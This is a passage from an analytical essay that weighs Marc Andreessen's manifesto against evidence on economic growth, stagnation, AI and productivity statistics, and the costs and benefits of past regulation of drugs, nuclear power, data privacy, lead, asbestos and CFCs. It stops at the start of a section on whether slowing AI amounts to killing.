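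On balance, then, the evidence favours growth, but how much good it does depends on who gets it. Satisfaction rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income improves it by about the same amount. Going from $2,000 to $4,000 a year does about as much for a person as going from $50,000 to $100,000, at a twenty-fifth of the cost. Growth is worth most in poor countries, and a technology developed in California does the most good if it reaches them. The United States remains an awkward case, and people who think that Americans mainly need more output should probably be less confident.

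### Degrowth

Degrowth advocates usually accept that poor countries should grow. They object to further growth in rich countries because more output brings more emissions and mining. Andreessen answers that American carbon emissions per person are lower than they were a century ago. That is true, but there are three times as many Americans, and warming depends on total emissions. Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel studied eleven rich countries that had recently cut their emissions while growing. They calculated in 2023 that at the same pace these countries would need more than two hundred years, on average, to cut emissions by 95 percent.

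This is a good argument for cutting emissions faster, but a poor one for ending growth. If a rich country stopped growing and kept its present power stations and cars, its emissions would stay the same. If it halved its output, a catastrophe far worse than the Depression, its emissions would fall by half. The rest of a 95 percent cut would still have to come from cleaner technology. Degrowth advocates have a stronger argument when they say that output is a bad measure of welfare, since it includes a coal-fired station's electricity but not the harm from its soot.

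Andreessen's claim that everything good is downstream of growth is much stronger than his argument needs. Friendship and music existed for tens of thousands of years in economies that hardly grew. Even some benefits that usually accompany growth have other causes. The demographer Samuel Preston estimated in 1975 that rising incomes explained only 10 to 25 percent of the worldwide increase in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. Most of the increase came from measures such as vaccines and malaria control, which countries could adopt while still poor. Preston's finding supports Andreessen's faith in technology but not his claim about growth.

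Andreessen also quotes a more careful remark by the economist Paul Collier, that growth won't solve every problem but that going without it is deadly. A case against slowing AI needs only the modest claim that growth does a lot of good and that losing some of it does real harm, though that harm can be worth accepting. The exaggerated claim that everything good depends on growth makes it easy to skip that judgment, because it leaves nothing to weigh against growth.

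### The stagnation thesis

Two books of the 2010s and a slogan persuaded many people that growth was failing. Cowen's *The Great Stagnation* (2011) argued that America had used up the easy gains from free land, the inventions of the late nineteenth century, and sending clever children to secondary school for the first time. He expected progress to revive eventually. The slogan, from Peter Thiel's investment firm, was that people had wanted flying cars and got 140 characters, then the maximum length of a tweet. Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who later made stagnation part of a religious argument, thinks that computing has advanced while transport, energy and medicine have not, and he blames regulation for much of this.

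It is hard to say what would test Thiel's view. In *Maybe There is No Technological Slowdown*, Clancy uses the example of air travel. Airliners fly no faster than they did decades ago, but they are safer, quieter and more fuel-efficient. There is no obvious way to add these changes up.

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the Northwestern University economist Robert Gordon used growth accounting to estimate that total factor productivity grew by 1.89 percent a year from 1920 to 1970, 0.57 percent from 1970 to 1994, 1.03 percent from 1994 to 2004 and 0.40 percent over the following decade. He explains the pattern by three industrial revolutions, which Econlib (2012) summarises: steam and railways, then electricity, engines, chemicals and running water, then computers. The inventions of the late nineteenth century changed nearly everything about daily life, but many of those changes,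 such as getting running water at home, could happen only once. Computers, by contrast, raised growth for about a decade.

Gordon (2014), in *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*, predicted that output per person would grow by only 0.9 percent a year for 25 to 40 years after 2007, down from 2.0 percent a year between 1891 and 2007. He forecast that labour productivity would grow by 1.3 percent a year. He blamed an ageing population, stalled education, inequality and public debt, and saw no sign that new inventions would make up for them.

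Cowen, Thiel and Gordon agree that growth slowed, but Andreessen's argument depends more on why it slowed. If regulators caused the slowdown, removing rules should reverse it, and it makes some sense to call stagnation an enemy. The label makes less sense if the slowdown came from arithmetic or the birth rate, because then there is no opponent.

### Are ideas harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. To count researchers consistently, it divides spending on research and development by the wages of highly educated workers. If research productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep an economy growing at a fixed percentage for ever.

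Their clearest case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That rate held steady from 1971 to 2014, while the research effort behind it rose by a factor of 18. So research productivity fell by the same factor, or 6.8 percent a year. By their most conservative count, it fell by a factor of 8. For the whole American economy, research effort has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s while growth has slowed somewhat, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

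These numbers sound worse than they are, because Bloom and colleagues define a new idea as one that raises productivity by a given percentage. Doubling the number of transistors meant adding 2,300 to Intel's first microprocessor, but billions to a chip in 2014. Each researcher was adding far more transistors than before, but it took more and more researchers to keep the number growing exponentially. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

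The result is a problem for the manifesto, which endorses Ray Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns", the claim that each advance speeds up the next, because the returns to each researcher have shrunk since the 1930s. An essay on a progress-studies forum, *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, argues in reply that people also get better at finding ideas, and that over the very long run growth has sped up more often than it has slowed. That's true of the move from farming to industry, but much of the acceleration came from having more people to look for ideas, and rich countries are running out of population growth.

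AI could change this, and the formula that Bloom and colleagues fit to their data shows how. In steady conditions,

growth of productivity = growth of research effort ÷ β

where β measures how quickly research gets harder as technology improves. For chips β is about 0.2, and for the whole economy about 3.4. Research effort has grown by 4.3 percent a year, which gives productivity growth of about 1.3 percent. If AI systems could do the work of researchers and made effective effort grow by 17 percent a year, the same formula would give 5 percent. This is a better economic argument for AI than anything in the manifesto, though it assumes that laboratories, clinical trials and factories could keep up with the ideas.

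Other economists doubt that a shortage of ideas is the problem. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of American firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research rose on average, but firms grew less than before once the study accounted for their patents. Patent counts are a doubtful measure of ideas, since firms sometimes file patents mainly to fend off lawsuits. But the magazine Asterisk reports that "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones, also rose relative to research spending. On this view, good ideas still appear, but the firms that have them win customers from weaker competitors more slowly than they once did. The reason might be regulation, monopoly power or poor judgement by investors, and Asterisk leaves the question open.

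### Fewer workers and more services

Dietrich Vollrath, an economist at the University of Houston, thinks most of the recent slowdown happened because things went well. Growth in American output per person fell from 2.25 percent a year in the late twentieth century to 1.00 percent in the first two decades of the twenty-first. In the breakdown Clancy reports, 0.80 points of the 1.25-point fall come from slower growth in human capital, as the number of workers per person fell, workers got older, hours got shorter and education levels stopped rising. Another 0.20 comes from the shift of spending from goods to services, 0.15 from slower movement of workers and business between firms, and 0.10 from people moving house less.

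The shift to services can lower growth even if no industry slows down. Suppose productivity grows by 3 percent a year in goods and 1 percent in services. If people spend 60 percent of their money on goods, average growth is 2.2 percent. If goods become so cheap that people spend only 40 percent of their money on them, the average falls to 1.8 percent. Productivity grows slowly in services because customers are often paying for somebody's time. Vollrath (2020) points out that diners complain if a restaurant halves its staff, but people buying a laptop don't care how many workers it took to make it.

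If these figures are right, deregulation would recover little of the lost growth. Vollrath found no sign that regulation or taxes explain the slowdown, and if anything, more heavily regulated states and industries grew faster. Rules might account for some of the 0.25 points that come from reduced movement, for example by limiting house-building in cities with good jobs. An extra quarter of a point a year would make people 28 percent richer after a century, which is worth having, but it wouldn't bring back the growth of the 1960s.

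Vollrath's account compares this century with the late twentieth, so it doesn't explain the slowdown around 1970 that concerns Cowen and Gordon. The Manhattan Institute's *‘Fully Grown’ Review* objects that more than a third of American output now comes from industries whose productivity has fallen since 2000, and that a shift in spending can't explain that fall. But Vollrath is persuasive on the role of ageing, and his view supports the case for AI more than the case for deregulation. If growth slowed because there are too few workers and too much work that requires human attention, machines that can do such work could speed it up again.

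### AI in the growth figures

Some opponents of regulation think this has begun. In June 2026 the advocacy group Unleash Prosperity predicted an AI boom and warned Washington not to obstruct it (Compton, 2026, *AI could unleash ‘single greatest productivity revolution’ if Washington avoids overreach*, Fox Business).

AI can do original intellectual work. In 2026 it solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, including the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for flowing air and water can break down. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) cite this result as a sign that AI is speeding up research. They expect large and lasting effects on productivity but judge the effect on the whole economy to be small so far. One reason is that most firms use AI lightly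 or not at all, and another is that a proof doesn't raise output until someone uses it to make something.

Official figures do show faster growth:

| Period | Output per hour, % a year | Total factor productivity, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The newest numbers are stronger still. Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). But a single quarter is weak evidence of a trend, and the bureau first estimated this one at 3.6 percent. Productivity rose 2.4 percent over the whole year. It has grown by an average of 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 2.2 percent since 1947, so U.S. productivity growth has only returned to about its postwar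 average.

That still counts against Gordon's forecast. He has bet Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford that productivity growth will average no more than 1.8 percent a year through the 2020s. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* gives the terms of the bet. Gordon will now win only if growth falls below about 0.8 percent a year for the rest of the decade.

Brynjolfsson can win the bet even if AI didn't cause the pickup in productivity growth. Carollo and colleagues note that most of the pickup came before generative AI had spread. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* goes further and argues that the boom disappears after adjusting for how hard firms are working the people and machines they already have. But Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity* for the Economic Innovation Group, reasons that AI becomes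 a more plausible cause the longer the faster growth lasts.

Data-centre construction is easier to measure than productivity, and people often confuse the two. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the construction boom. He found that the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026, because the United States imports most of the equipment. Adding the effect of higher share prices, which encourage people to spend, brings the total to 0.6 percent. Both effects come from spending and would appear even if the data centres turned out to be useless. Furman calls the signs that AI is making workers more productive "debatable and not large" and leaves them out of the estimate.

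He had given a rough estimate of them in July. Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), quotes him as saying that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019, a small part of the roughly 14 percent rise in productivity over that time. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng that AI had raised productivity in some fields, but that no "AI miracle" explained the national figures for 2024 and 2025.

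Optimists have a reasonable explanation for the delay. Solow joked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and within a decade they were visible there too. Bove (2026), in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient*, draws the parallel with AI. Firms first spend time and money reorganising themselves around a new technology, which lowers measured productivity, and benefit later. Economists call this the J-curve. Brynjolfsson argued in February that the "harvest phase" had started (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). He estimated that productivity grew by 2.7 percent in 2025, but the official figure a month later was 2.2 percent, so he may have been too early. The statistics may also miss some of the benefit because GDP largely ignores free services, including chatbots,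 as RAND notes. But GDP also missed much of the value of antibiotics and electric light, so this doesn't show that the recent slowdown wasn't real.

How long the benefit lasts depends on what kind of invention AI is. A better oven raises output once, while a microscope can raise growth for decades because it helps people make further discoveries. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI is like the microscope, and this year's mathematics is further evidence of this. Furman forecasts that productivity growth will rise from 1.5 percent a year to about 2.5 percent, well short of the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

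Even that would be an excellent result, and it allows a rough estimate of what delay would cost. If a policy permanently prevented the extra percentage point of growth, people a century from now would have little more than a third of the income they could have had. If it delayed the faster growth by a year, income in every later year would be about 1 percent lower than it could have been. In today's American economy that is more than $300 billion a year, a serious loss if the policy achieves nothing. But it is a small fraction of the loss from permanently slower growth, which the compounding argument brings to mind, and most proposals to restrain AI would at worst cause a delay.

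## What regulation has cost and saved: evidence from earlier technologies

It is hard to tell from a rule's wording whether it will only delay a useful technology or stop it for good. But governments have regulated medicines, nuclear power, chemicals and personal data long enough for economists to estimate the results, and some of those estimates are the best evidence accelerationists have.

### Medicines

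Before 1962, an American drug company had to show that a new drug was safe, and could sell it unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected within 180 days. The 1962 Kefauver-Harris amendments removed the time limit, required proof that the drug worked, and gave the FDA control over how companies tested drugs on people. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to determine whether these changes had benefited patients.

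Drug companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, but 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman fitted an equation to data from 1948 to 1962, using the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already on sale. The equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole fall to the law.

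This would have been no loss if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman estimated their value from consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. He compared each drug's sales in its first year with its sales in its fourth, reasoning that patients and doctors would by then have abandoned drugs that didn't work. They had abandoned very few, even among drugs introduced before the law, so he concluded that useless new drugs had never been much of a problem. He estimated that the law cost patients $330 million to $400 million a year, about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions.

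The fall in new drugs is the better supported of the two claims. Fifteen years of data are a weak basis for a forecast, and the thalidomide scare might have made companies more cautious under any law. But Britain had the same scare and did not yet require proof that drugs worked. The United States introduced 1.13 new drugs for every British one in 1960–61, but only 0.52 in 1966–71. This drop is hard to explain without the amendments. Development times also grew from a couple of years to most of a decade by the mid-1970s, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group. Critics called the result the "drug lag".

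Peltzman's valuation is shakier, because it assumes that people can tell whether a drug works by using it. They can with a sleeping pill, but not with some heart drugs. In the 1980s American doctors gave encainide and flecainide to heart-attack survivors because the drugs visibly suppressed irregular heartbeats. When researchers ran a trial on about 1,500 such patients, 63 of those taking the drugs died, against 26 in a group of nearly the same size taking a placebo. Doctors treating patients one at a time had not noticed the harm. The FDA had approved both drugs, so the case does not show regulators succeeding, but only a controlled trial could have revealed the problem.

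One of Peltzman's own checks also counts against his conclusion. In the American Medical Association's evaluations, he found doubts about the effectiveness or value of 16 of 80 new compounds from 1960–62, but only 9 of 94 from 1964–70. He gave this little weight because the money wasted on such drugs was about a third of the surplus in both periods. His main calculation also left out new combinations of old ingredients, which far outnumbered new compounds and which the association's experts particularly disliked. By 1984 the FDA had finished reviewing some 3,400 products from before 1962 and judged about 1,050 of them ineffective.

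Thalidomide is the usual reply to all this. The sedative caused severe deformities in about 10,000 babies, most of them in Europe. In the United States, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the manufacturer for more evidence of safety from September 1960 until the danger became known late in 1961. She did this under the old law, so thalidomide is an excellent argument for testing safety before sale but has little bearing on the requirement to prove that drugs work. It also supports the new controls on testing, because the company had given the drug to American doctors for trials with hardly any supervision. Peltzman left safety out of his 1973 article, but his longer study included it and still found a net cost. According to a summary in Reason at the time, that study estimated the benefit of preventing a disaster like thalidomide through two extra years of testing.

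Waiting to approve beta blockers, a family of heart drugs, had mixed effects. British doctors could prescribe several of them years before American doctors could. When the FDA approved one for heart-attack survivors in 1981, it expected the drug to save thousands of lives a year. But another, practolol, which the FDA never approved, went on sale in Britain in 1970 and damaged many patients' eyes before its maker withdrew it.

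Regulators conventionally accept a 2.5 percent chance that a trial will pass a drug that does nothing. Lowering that chance means larger and slower trials or more rejections of drugs that work. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, looked for the threshold that would do patients the least expected harm, given how much damage each disease does. The best threshold was about 28 percent for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has no good treatment, and about 1.2 percent, stricter than the present rule, for prostate cancer, which many men live with for years.

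FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an article from a free-market foundation, uses an earlier version of this work to argue that the FDA is far too conservative. That reading is selective, given the result for prostate cancer, but the article's point about incentives is good. Newspapers can find the victims when the FDA approves a bad drug, but nobody blames the agency for the people who die because it rejected a good one, which the article calls an "invisible graveyard". An official who wants to avoid scandal will therefore be too strict about pancreatic cancer, where strictness does the most damage. The FDA has begun to vary its standards somewhat since 1992, when it started approving some drugs for serious diseases on early signs of benefit.

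### Nuclear power

Coal causes about 25 deaths for every terawatt-hour of electricity, oil 18 and gas 3, mostly through air pollution, according to Our World in Data. Nuclear power causes about 0.03, about the same as wind and solar, even including the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Estimates of the eventual cancer deaths from Chernobyl vary widely, but even if the accident kills 60,000 people, a high estimate, the nuclear figure rises only to about 0.6, a fortieth of coal's.

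Germany decided in 2011, within months of the Fukushima accident, to close all its reactors by 2022. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, studied the ten closures up to 2017. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly records of demand, weather, fuel prices and power station output, then used it to predict what each station would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. A simple comparison of coal use before and after 2011 would have hidden the effect of the closures, because Germany was also building wind and solar power very quickly.

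Germany's nuclear phase-out reduced nuclear output by about 53 terawatt-hours a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 terawatt-hours of that, and imports and gas replaced most of the rest. Jarvis and his colleagues estimated that the extra air pollution caused more than 1,100 deaths a year. When they used readings from pollution monitors instead of the power stations' reported emissions, the estimated damage was about half as large. Either way, the scale is plausible, since 28.5 terawatt-hours of coal power at 25 deaths per terawatt-hour would mean about 700 deaths. In the later published version, Jarvis and his colleagues estimate the total cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

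Against this they set the lower risk of accidents and the reduced waste, which they valued at $0.2 billion a year, or about $2 billion under assumptions ten times as pessimistic. The cost of Fukushima, estimated at up to $750 billion, allows a rough check. To offset even €3 billion a year, an accident that expensive would have to happen at the closed German reactors about once in 220 years. Reactors worldwide have had two accidents on that scale in some 20,000 reactor-years, which for eight or ten reactors means about one in a thousand years or more. So the phase-out was probably a serious mistake, though at the low end of the estimates the margin is smaller than the death rates suggest.

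Germany could also have closed its coal stations before its reactors, or closed both more slowly, so the deaths are evidence against the order of the closures as well as against caution. Even so, 81 percent of Germans supported the policy in a 2015 survey cited by Deschenes (2022) in *Out of phase*. Deschenes suggests this is partly because people remember Chernobyl, while no doctor can trace a particular death to a particular coal station.

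Electricity prices rose in Japan after it shut down its reactors following the Fukushima accident. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied 21 large cities, home to 28 percent of the population, and found that the higher prices led people to use less electricity and that more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated that the price increases caused at least 1,280 deaths in those cities between 2011 and 2014. Japanese authorities have attributed one death to radiation from the accident and more than 2,000 to the strain of the precautionary evacuation.

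Accelerationists also blame regulators for making new American reactors too expensive to build. Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that plants finished in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, while plants of the same types routinely took 150 to 200 months by the late 1970s. Construction costs before interest rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity to nearly $11,000.

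According to federal cost records, 72 percent of the increase in nuclear plant construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, meaning design, purchasing, scheduling and supervision, rather than materials and construction labour. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that safety rules explained only part of the rising cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, and that falling productivity among workers on site explained a good deal as well. According to MIT News's summary of the paper, repeating an existing design cost more than building it the first time, the opposite of what happens in most industries. The National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023) also traces overruns to project management, especially of the ordinary civil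 engineering, and recommends finishing the design before starting to build.

These findings do not show that regulation was blameless, because its effects are hard to separate from those of management. Federal rules require builders to document every weld and cable and usually to correct any deviation before work continues. In a 2010 study cited by Pielke, the regulator's staff estimated that this added 15 to 25 percent to construction costs. Some of that would appear in the accounts as supervision. When regulators demanded changes halfway through construction, the time workers spent idle would have looked like poor productivity. An executive order of May 2025 told the regulator to set clearer limits on such changes, but Congress has not put the limits into law. South Korea kept its costs under control while regulating its reactors, mainly by building the same few designs repeatedly. That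 suggests a country can have safe reactors at a tolerable price, and that unstable rules and bad management made each other worse in the United States.

The American nuclear record also suggests that restraint can do more than delay a technology. No reactor begun after 1978 entered service until 2023. High interest rates and slower growth in demand were major causes, but nobody who tightened the safety rules in the 1970s was proposing a gap of more than forty years. By the end of it, many of the people who knew how to build reactors had retired.

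### Privacy law and French firms

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gave people new rights over their personal data and allowed fines on companies of up to €20 million or 4 percent of annual revenue, whichever was larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47 percent.

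Developers can seldom tell in advance which apps people will want, so a law that discourages new apps can prevent popular ones as well as failures. Janßen and her colleagues found that the number of new apps reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Using a model of how users choose apps, they estimated that the benefit to users would eventually fall by 32 percent. This supports a point accelerationists often make, that the main harm of a rule may be the loss of products that are never made.

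Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the apps had disappeared mainly for another reason. In December 2017 Google announced that it would require apps to work with recent versions of its software, and during 2018 it carried out the first large removal of apps in its store's ten-year history. The decline began in late March, when the store lost 116,654 apps in a single day, nearly two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, lost about 8 percent of its apps in the period before the law and 10 percent in the period after. The GDPR applied to apps in both stores, so if it had eliminated a third of the apps in Google's, it should also have clearly increased losses in Apple's.

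This objection is convincing against the claim about disappearing apps, but less complete against the claim about new apps. Google had also tightened its checks on new submissions, which would have kept some out. But in a 2019 survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and her colleagues, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the law, and one in eleven said they had decided against launching one. Those answers suggest a meaningful loss of apps, though probably a smaller one than the headline figures. The estimate also leaves out the value of privacy. Apps became less intrusive after 2018, though this partly continued an earlier trend.

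Evidence from France is cleaner because the rules there apply to some firms but not to others that are almost identical. A French company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of its payroll, create a health and safety committee and accept a union representative, among other duties. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The impact of regulation on innovation*, found that the share of firms producing innovations dips just below 50 employees, where a new product that makes a firm grow would also bring it these duties.

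Firms of that size might differ from others in other ways, so Aghion and colleagues ran a second test. They looked for moments when foreign demand for a firm's products rose for reasons outside the firm's control. Most firms responded by innovating more, but those just under the threshold responded much less. By fitting a model of the whole economy to these results, they estimate that the rules act like a 2.6 percent tax on profits and reduce innovation by 5.7 percent. That lowers annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent, which would leave people about 9 percent poorer after a century than they would be without the rules.

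The estimate does not include what French workers gain from the rules. The whole loss is in incremental patents, meaning those that later inventors seldom cite or whose wording is not very new. A firm that has to cross the threshold anyway may as well try for an innovation big enough to justify the added duties. If the same is true elsewhere, rules of this kind reduce small improvements more than breakthroughs. Part of the loss comes from the sudden step at 50 employees, and legislators could reduce it by phasing the duties in as firms grow. Those who write AI laws face the same choice between a sudden step and a gradual one when they exempt developers below a certain revenue or amount of computing power.

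### Lead, asbestos and ozone

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped petrol engines from knocking. Several workers at the plants that made the compound soon died of lead poisoning, and in 1925 scientists warned the US government that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. A government committee found no good grounds for a ban and called for more research. The industry paid for and largely controlled that research for the next forty years.

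The United States began to remove lead from petrol in the 1970s, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that cleaned up other pollution. Between 1976 and 1980 the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37 percent, closely following the amount in petrol. In 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency calculated that the benefits of removing most of the remaining lead would be about ten times the costs. Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points. A ban in 1925 would not have been expensive by comparison, since General Motors already knew that alcohol also prevented engine knocking. It would probably have raised economic growth, because people with healthier brains work better.

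Asbestos doesn't burn, and it prevented fires in ships, theatres and schools. British factory inspectors reported in 1898 that its dust was damaging workers' lungs. Britain limited the dust in some factories from 1931 and banned the last type of asbestos in 1999. About 5,000 people a year still die there from past exposure, because the cancers usually take 20 to 50 years to appear. This delay also meant that lawsuits, the remedy that opponents of advance regulation generally prefer, came too late. By the time American workers could prove that asbestos had harmed them, the claims were so large that the leading manufacturer, Johns-Manville, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. The Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses in 1989, a court struck down most of the ban two years later, and the agency did not ban the last type in use until 2024.

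Midgley also led the development of chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, to replace the poisonous gases in early refrigerators. CFCs were safe in the kitchen, but in 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that they would drift up to the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while aircraft were still collecting the measurements that tied the hole firmly to CFCs. The first version required only that rich countries halve their use of CFCs. As the evidence improved, governments tightened it to require a complete phase-out.

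Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and use of the ozone-depleting substances it controls has fallen by about 99 percent. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066. The Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty and its amendments will prevent 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. If governments had waited until people began to fall ill, they would have acted decades too late, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for fifty to a hundred years. Some of the replacement chemicals are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too.

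### When a rule does more good than harm

The ozone treaty succeeded largely because it was easier to reverse than the damage it was meant to prevent. If Molina and Rowland had been wrong, manufacturers could have gone back to making CFCs at a modest loss. Germany had the opposite problem when it closed its nuclear reactors, because a reactor that has been shut for years is difficult to restart, while the coal stations could have closed at any time. In AI, a company can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad legal advice, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. Restrictions on AI can also be more or less permanent. A six-month moratorium ends by itself unless governments extend it, whereas an agency that licenses AI systems could adopt practices like those of the American nuclear regulator and keep them for decades.

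Regulation also depends on which victims the public can see. Accelerationists are right that people who die from coal smoke or for want of a new drug attract less attention than victims of thalidomide or Chernobyl, and that this makes officials too cautious. But lead and asbestos also killed people whose deaths were hard to connect to the cause, while the benefits, such as fast cars and fireproof buildings, were easy to see, and this made officials too lax. Officials could make either mistake with AI. A patient will never know that slower research deprived her of a treatment, and a job applicant will probably never know that a biased program rejected him.

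It makes sense to allow a product and correct it later when people learn quickly from small failures. This is true of most apps and most office uses of AI, so the evidence from Google's store and from French firms bears more directly on ordinary AI laws than the evidence from nuclear power does. Broad paperwork requirements could discourage many useful small products and prevent very little harm. Medicines need more care because harm can be slow or hard to spot, but a drug is the same substance in every patient, and researchers can give it to half of a group and compare. They can test an AI system that reads X-rays in much the same way. A general-purpose model is harder to test because people will use it for things nobody anticipated.

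None of these cases closely matches the most capable AI systems or the catastrophes that some people fear from them. Engineers know how safe reactors are because reactors have run for decades and sometimes failed, and Europe survived even the worst failure. No such record exists for machines more capable than people. Without one, accelerationists can't use the nuclear death rates to show that AI fears are exaggerated, nor can their opponents treat AI's dangers as being as well established as those of asbestos.

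The Montreal Protocol, which phased out CFCs to protect the ozone layer, looks like the most encouraging model for an agreement to restrain AI, since a small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs and a small number now train the most powerful AI. But an AI agreement would need much closer inspection and heavier penalties. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, could sell the replacement chemicals, while a laboratory that agreed to stop training more capable models would have no replacement to sell, and its government might also fear losing military strength.

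## Is slowing AI a form of killing?

Deaths from coal smoke and delayed drugs show that restraint can kill people. Andreessen's manifesto makes a much stronger accusation about AI: if somebody prevents an AI from existing, the deaths it could have prevented are "a form of murder". He doesn't say who is guilty of it, but 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* took him to mean regulators. That is the natural reading, since they are best placed to stop a company from building something.

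The accusation that slowing AI is murder is correct only if four claims are all true: that AI would have saved the people who died, that the delay caused their deaths, that preventing a rescue is morally like killing, and that whoever caused the delay had the state of mind that makes a killing murder.

### The people AI would have saved

Sometimes it is fairly clear that AI would have saved lives. Suppose a city bans driverless taxis after trials showed that they kill fewer people per mile than human drivers. Anyone can use the two death rates and the number of miles the taxis would have driven to estimate how many people die as a result, even though nobody can identify them.

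The claim is weaker for an AI that nobody has built. A moratorium on training larger models would leave hospitals free to use the models they already have, so any harm to patients would depend on what larger models would have discovered and how soon those discoveries would have helped. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) defends taking large risks to get very advanced AI, but he doubts that systems just short of that level would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach patients around the world.

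Slow trials alone don't justify delaying drug discovery. If a drug takes three months to discover and eight years to test, discovering it a year late still means selling it a year late. But if researchers already have more promising compounds than they can test, a year without new ones may not delay any treatment. Andreessen ignores this difference when he claims that any deceleration of AI will cost lives.

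### Ambulances and hospitals

Suppose a man parks his van across a road to stop an ambulance, and the patient inside dies of a heart attack. Most people would say that he killed her. Now suppose a town council decides not to pay for a new hospital, and over the next ten years some residents die whom the hospital would have saved. At most, the council let them die. The difference is that the man interfered with help that other people were already giving, while the council declined to provide help of its own. It can't be that the patient would have lived if he had acted differently, because the same is true of the council and the residents.

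Slowing AI by law is more like a third case, where a charity wants to build the hospital with its own money and the council refuses permission. Like the man with the van, the council is interfering with somebody else's rescue. Andreessen's accusation therefore has some force, and he doesn't have to claim that every failure to save a life is a killing, because he writes only about AI that somebody prevented from existing. But how badly the council has behaved depends on its reason. It would be terrible to refuse permission in order to protect the view from a golf course, but the council may be right to refuse if the site lies below a dam that engineers expect to burst, even though some people will die for lack of a hospital.

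Some philosophers deny that the difference between killing and letting die matters in itself. In 1975 James Rachels imagined two men who each stand to inherit money if a young cousin dies. One drowns his cousin in the bath. The other goes into the bathroom meaning to do the same, but sees the boy slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. Rachels thought the two men equally bad, and it is hard to disagree.

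But both of them wanted the child dead, so the example shows only that letting someone die can be as bad as killing. If letting someone die were always as bad, nearly everyone would be a killer, because nearly everyone could give more money to charities that prevent malaria. Andreessen's firm set aside less than 5% of the money it raised in January 2026 for biology and health care, and nobody thinks that spending the rest on other things was a form of murder.

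### Intent

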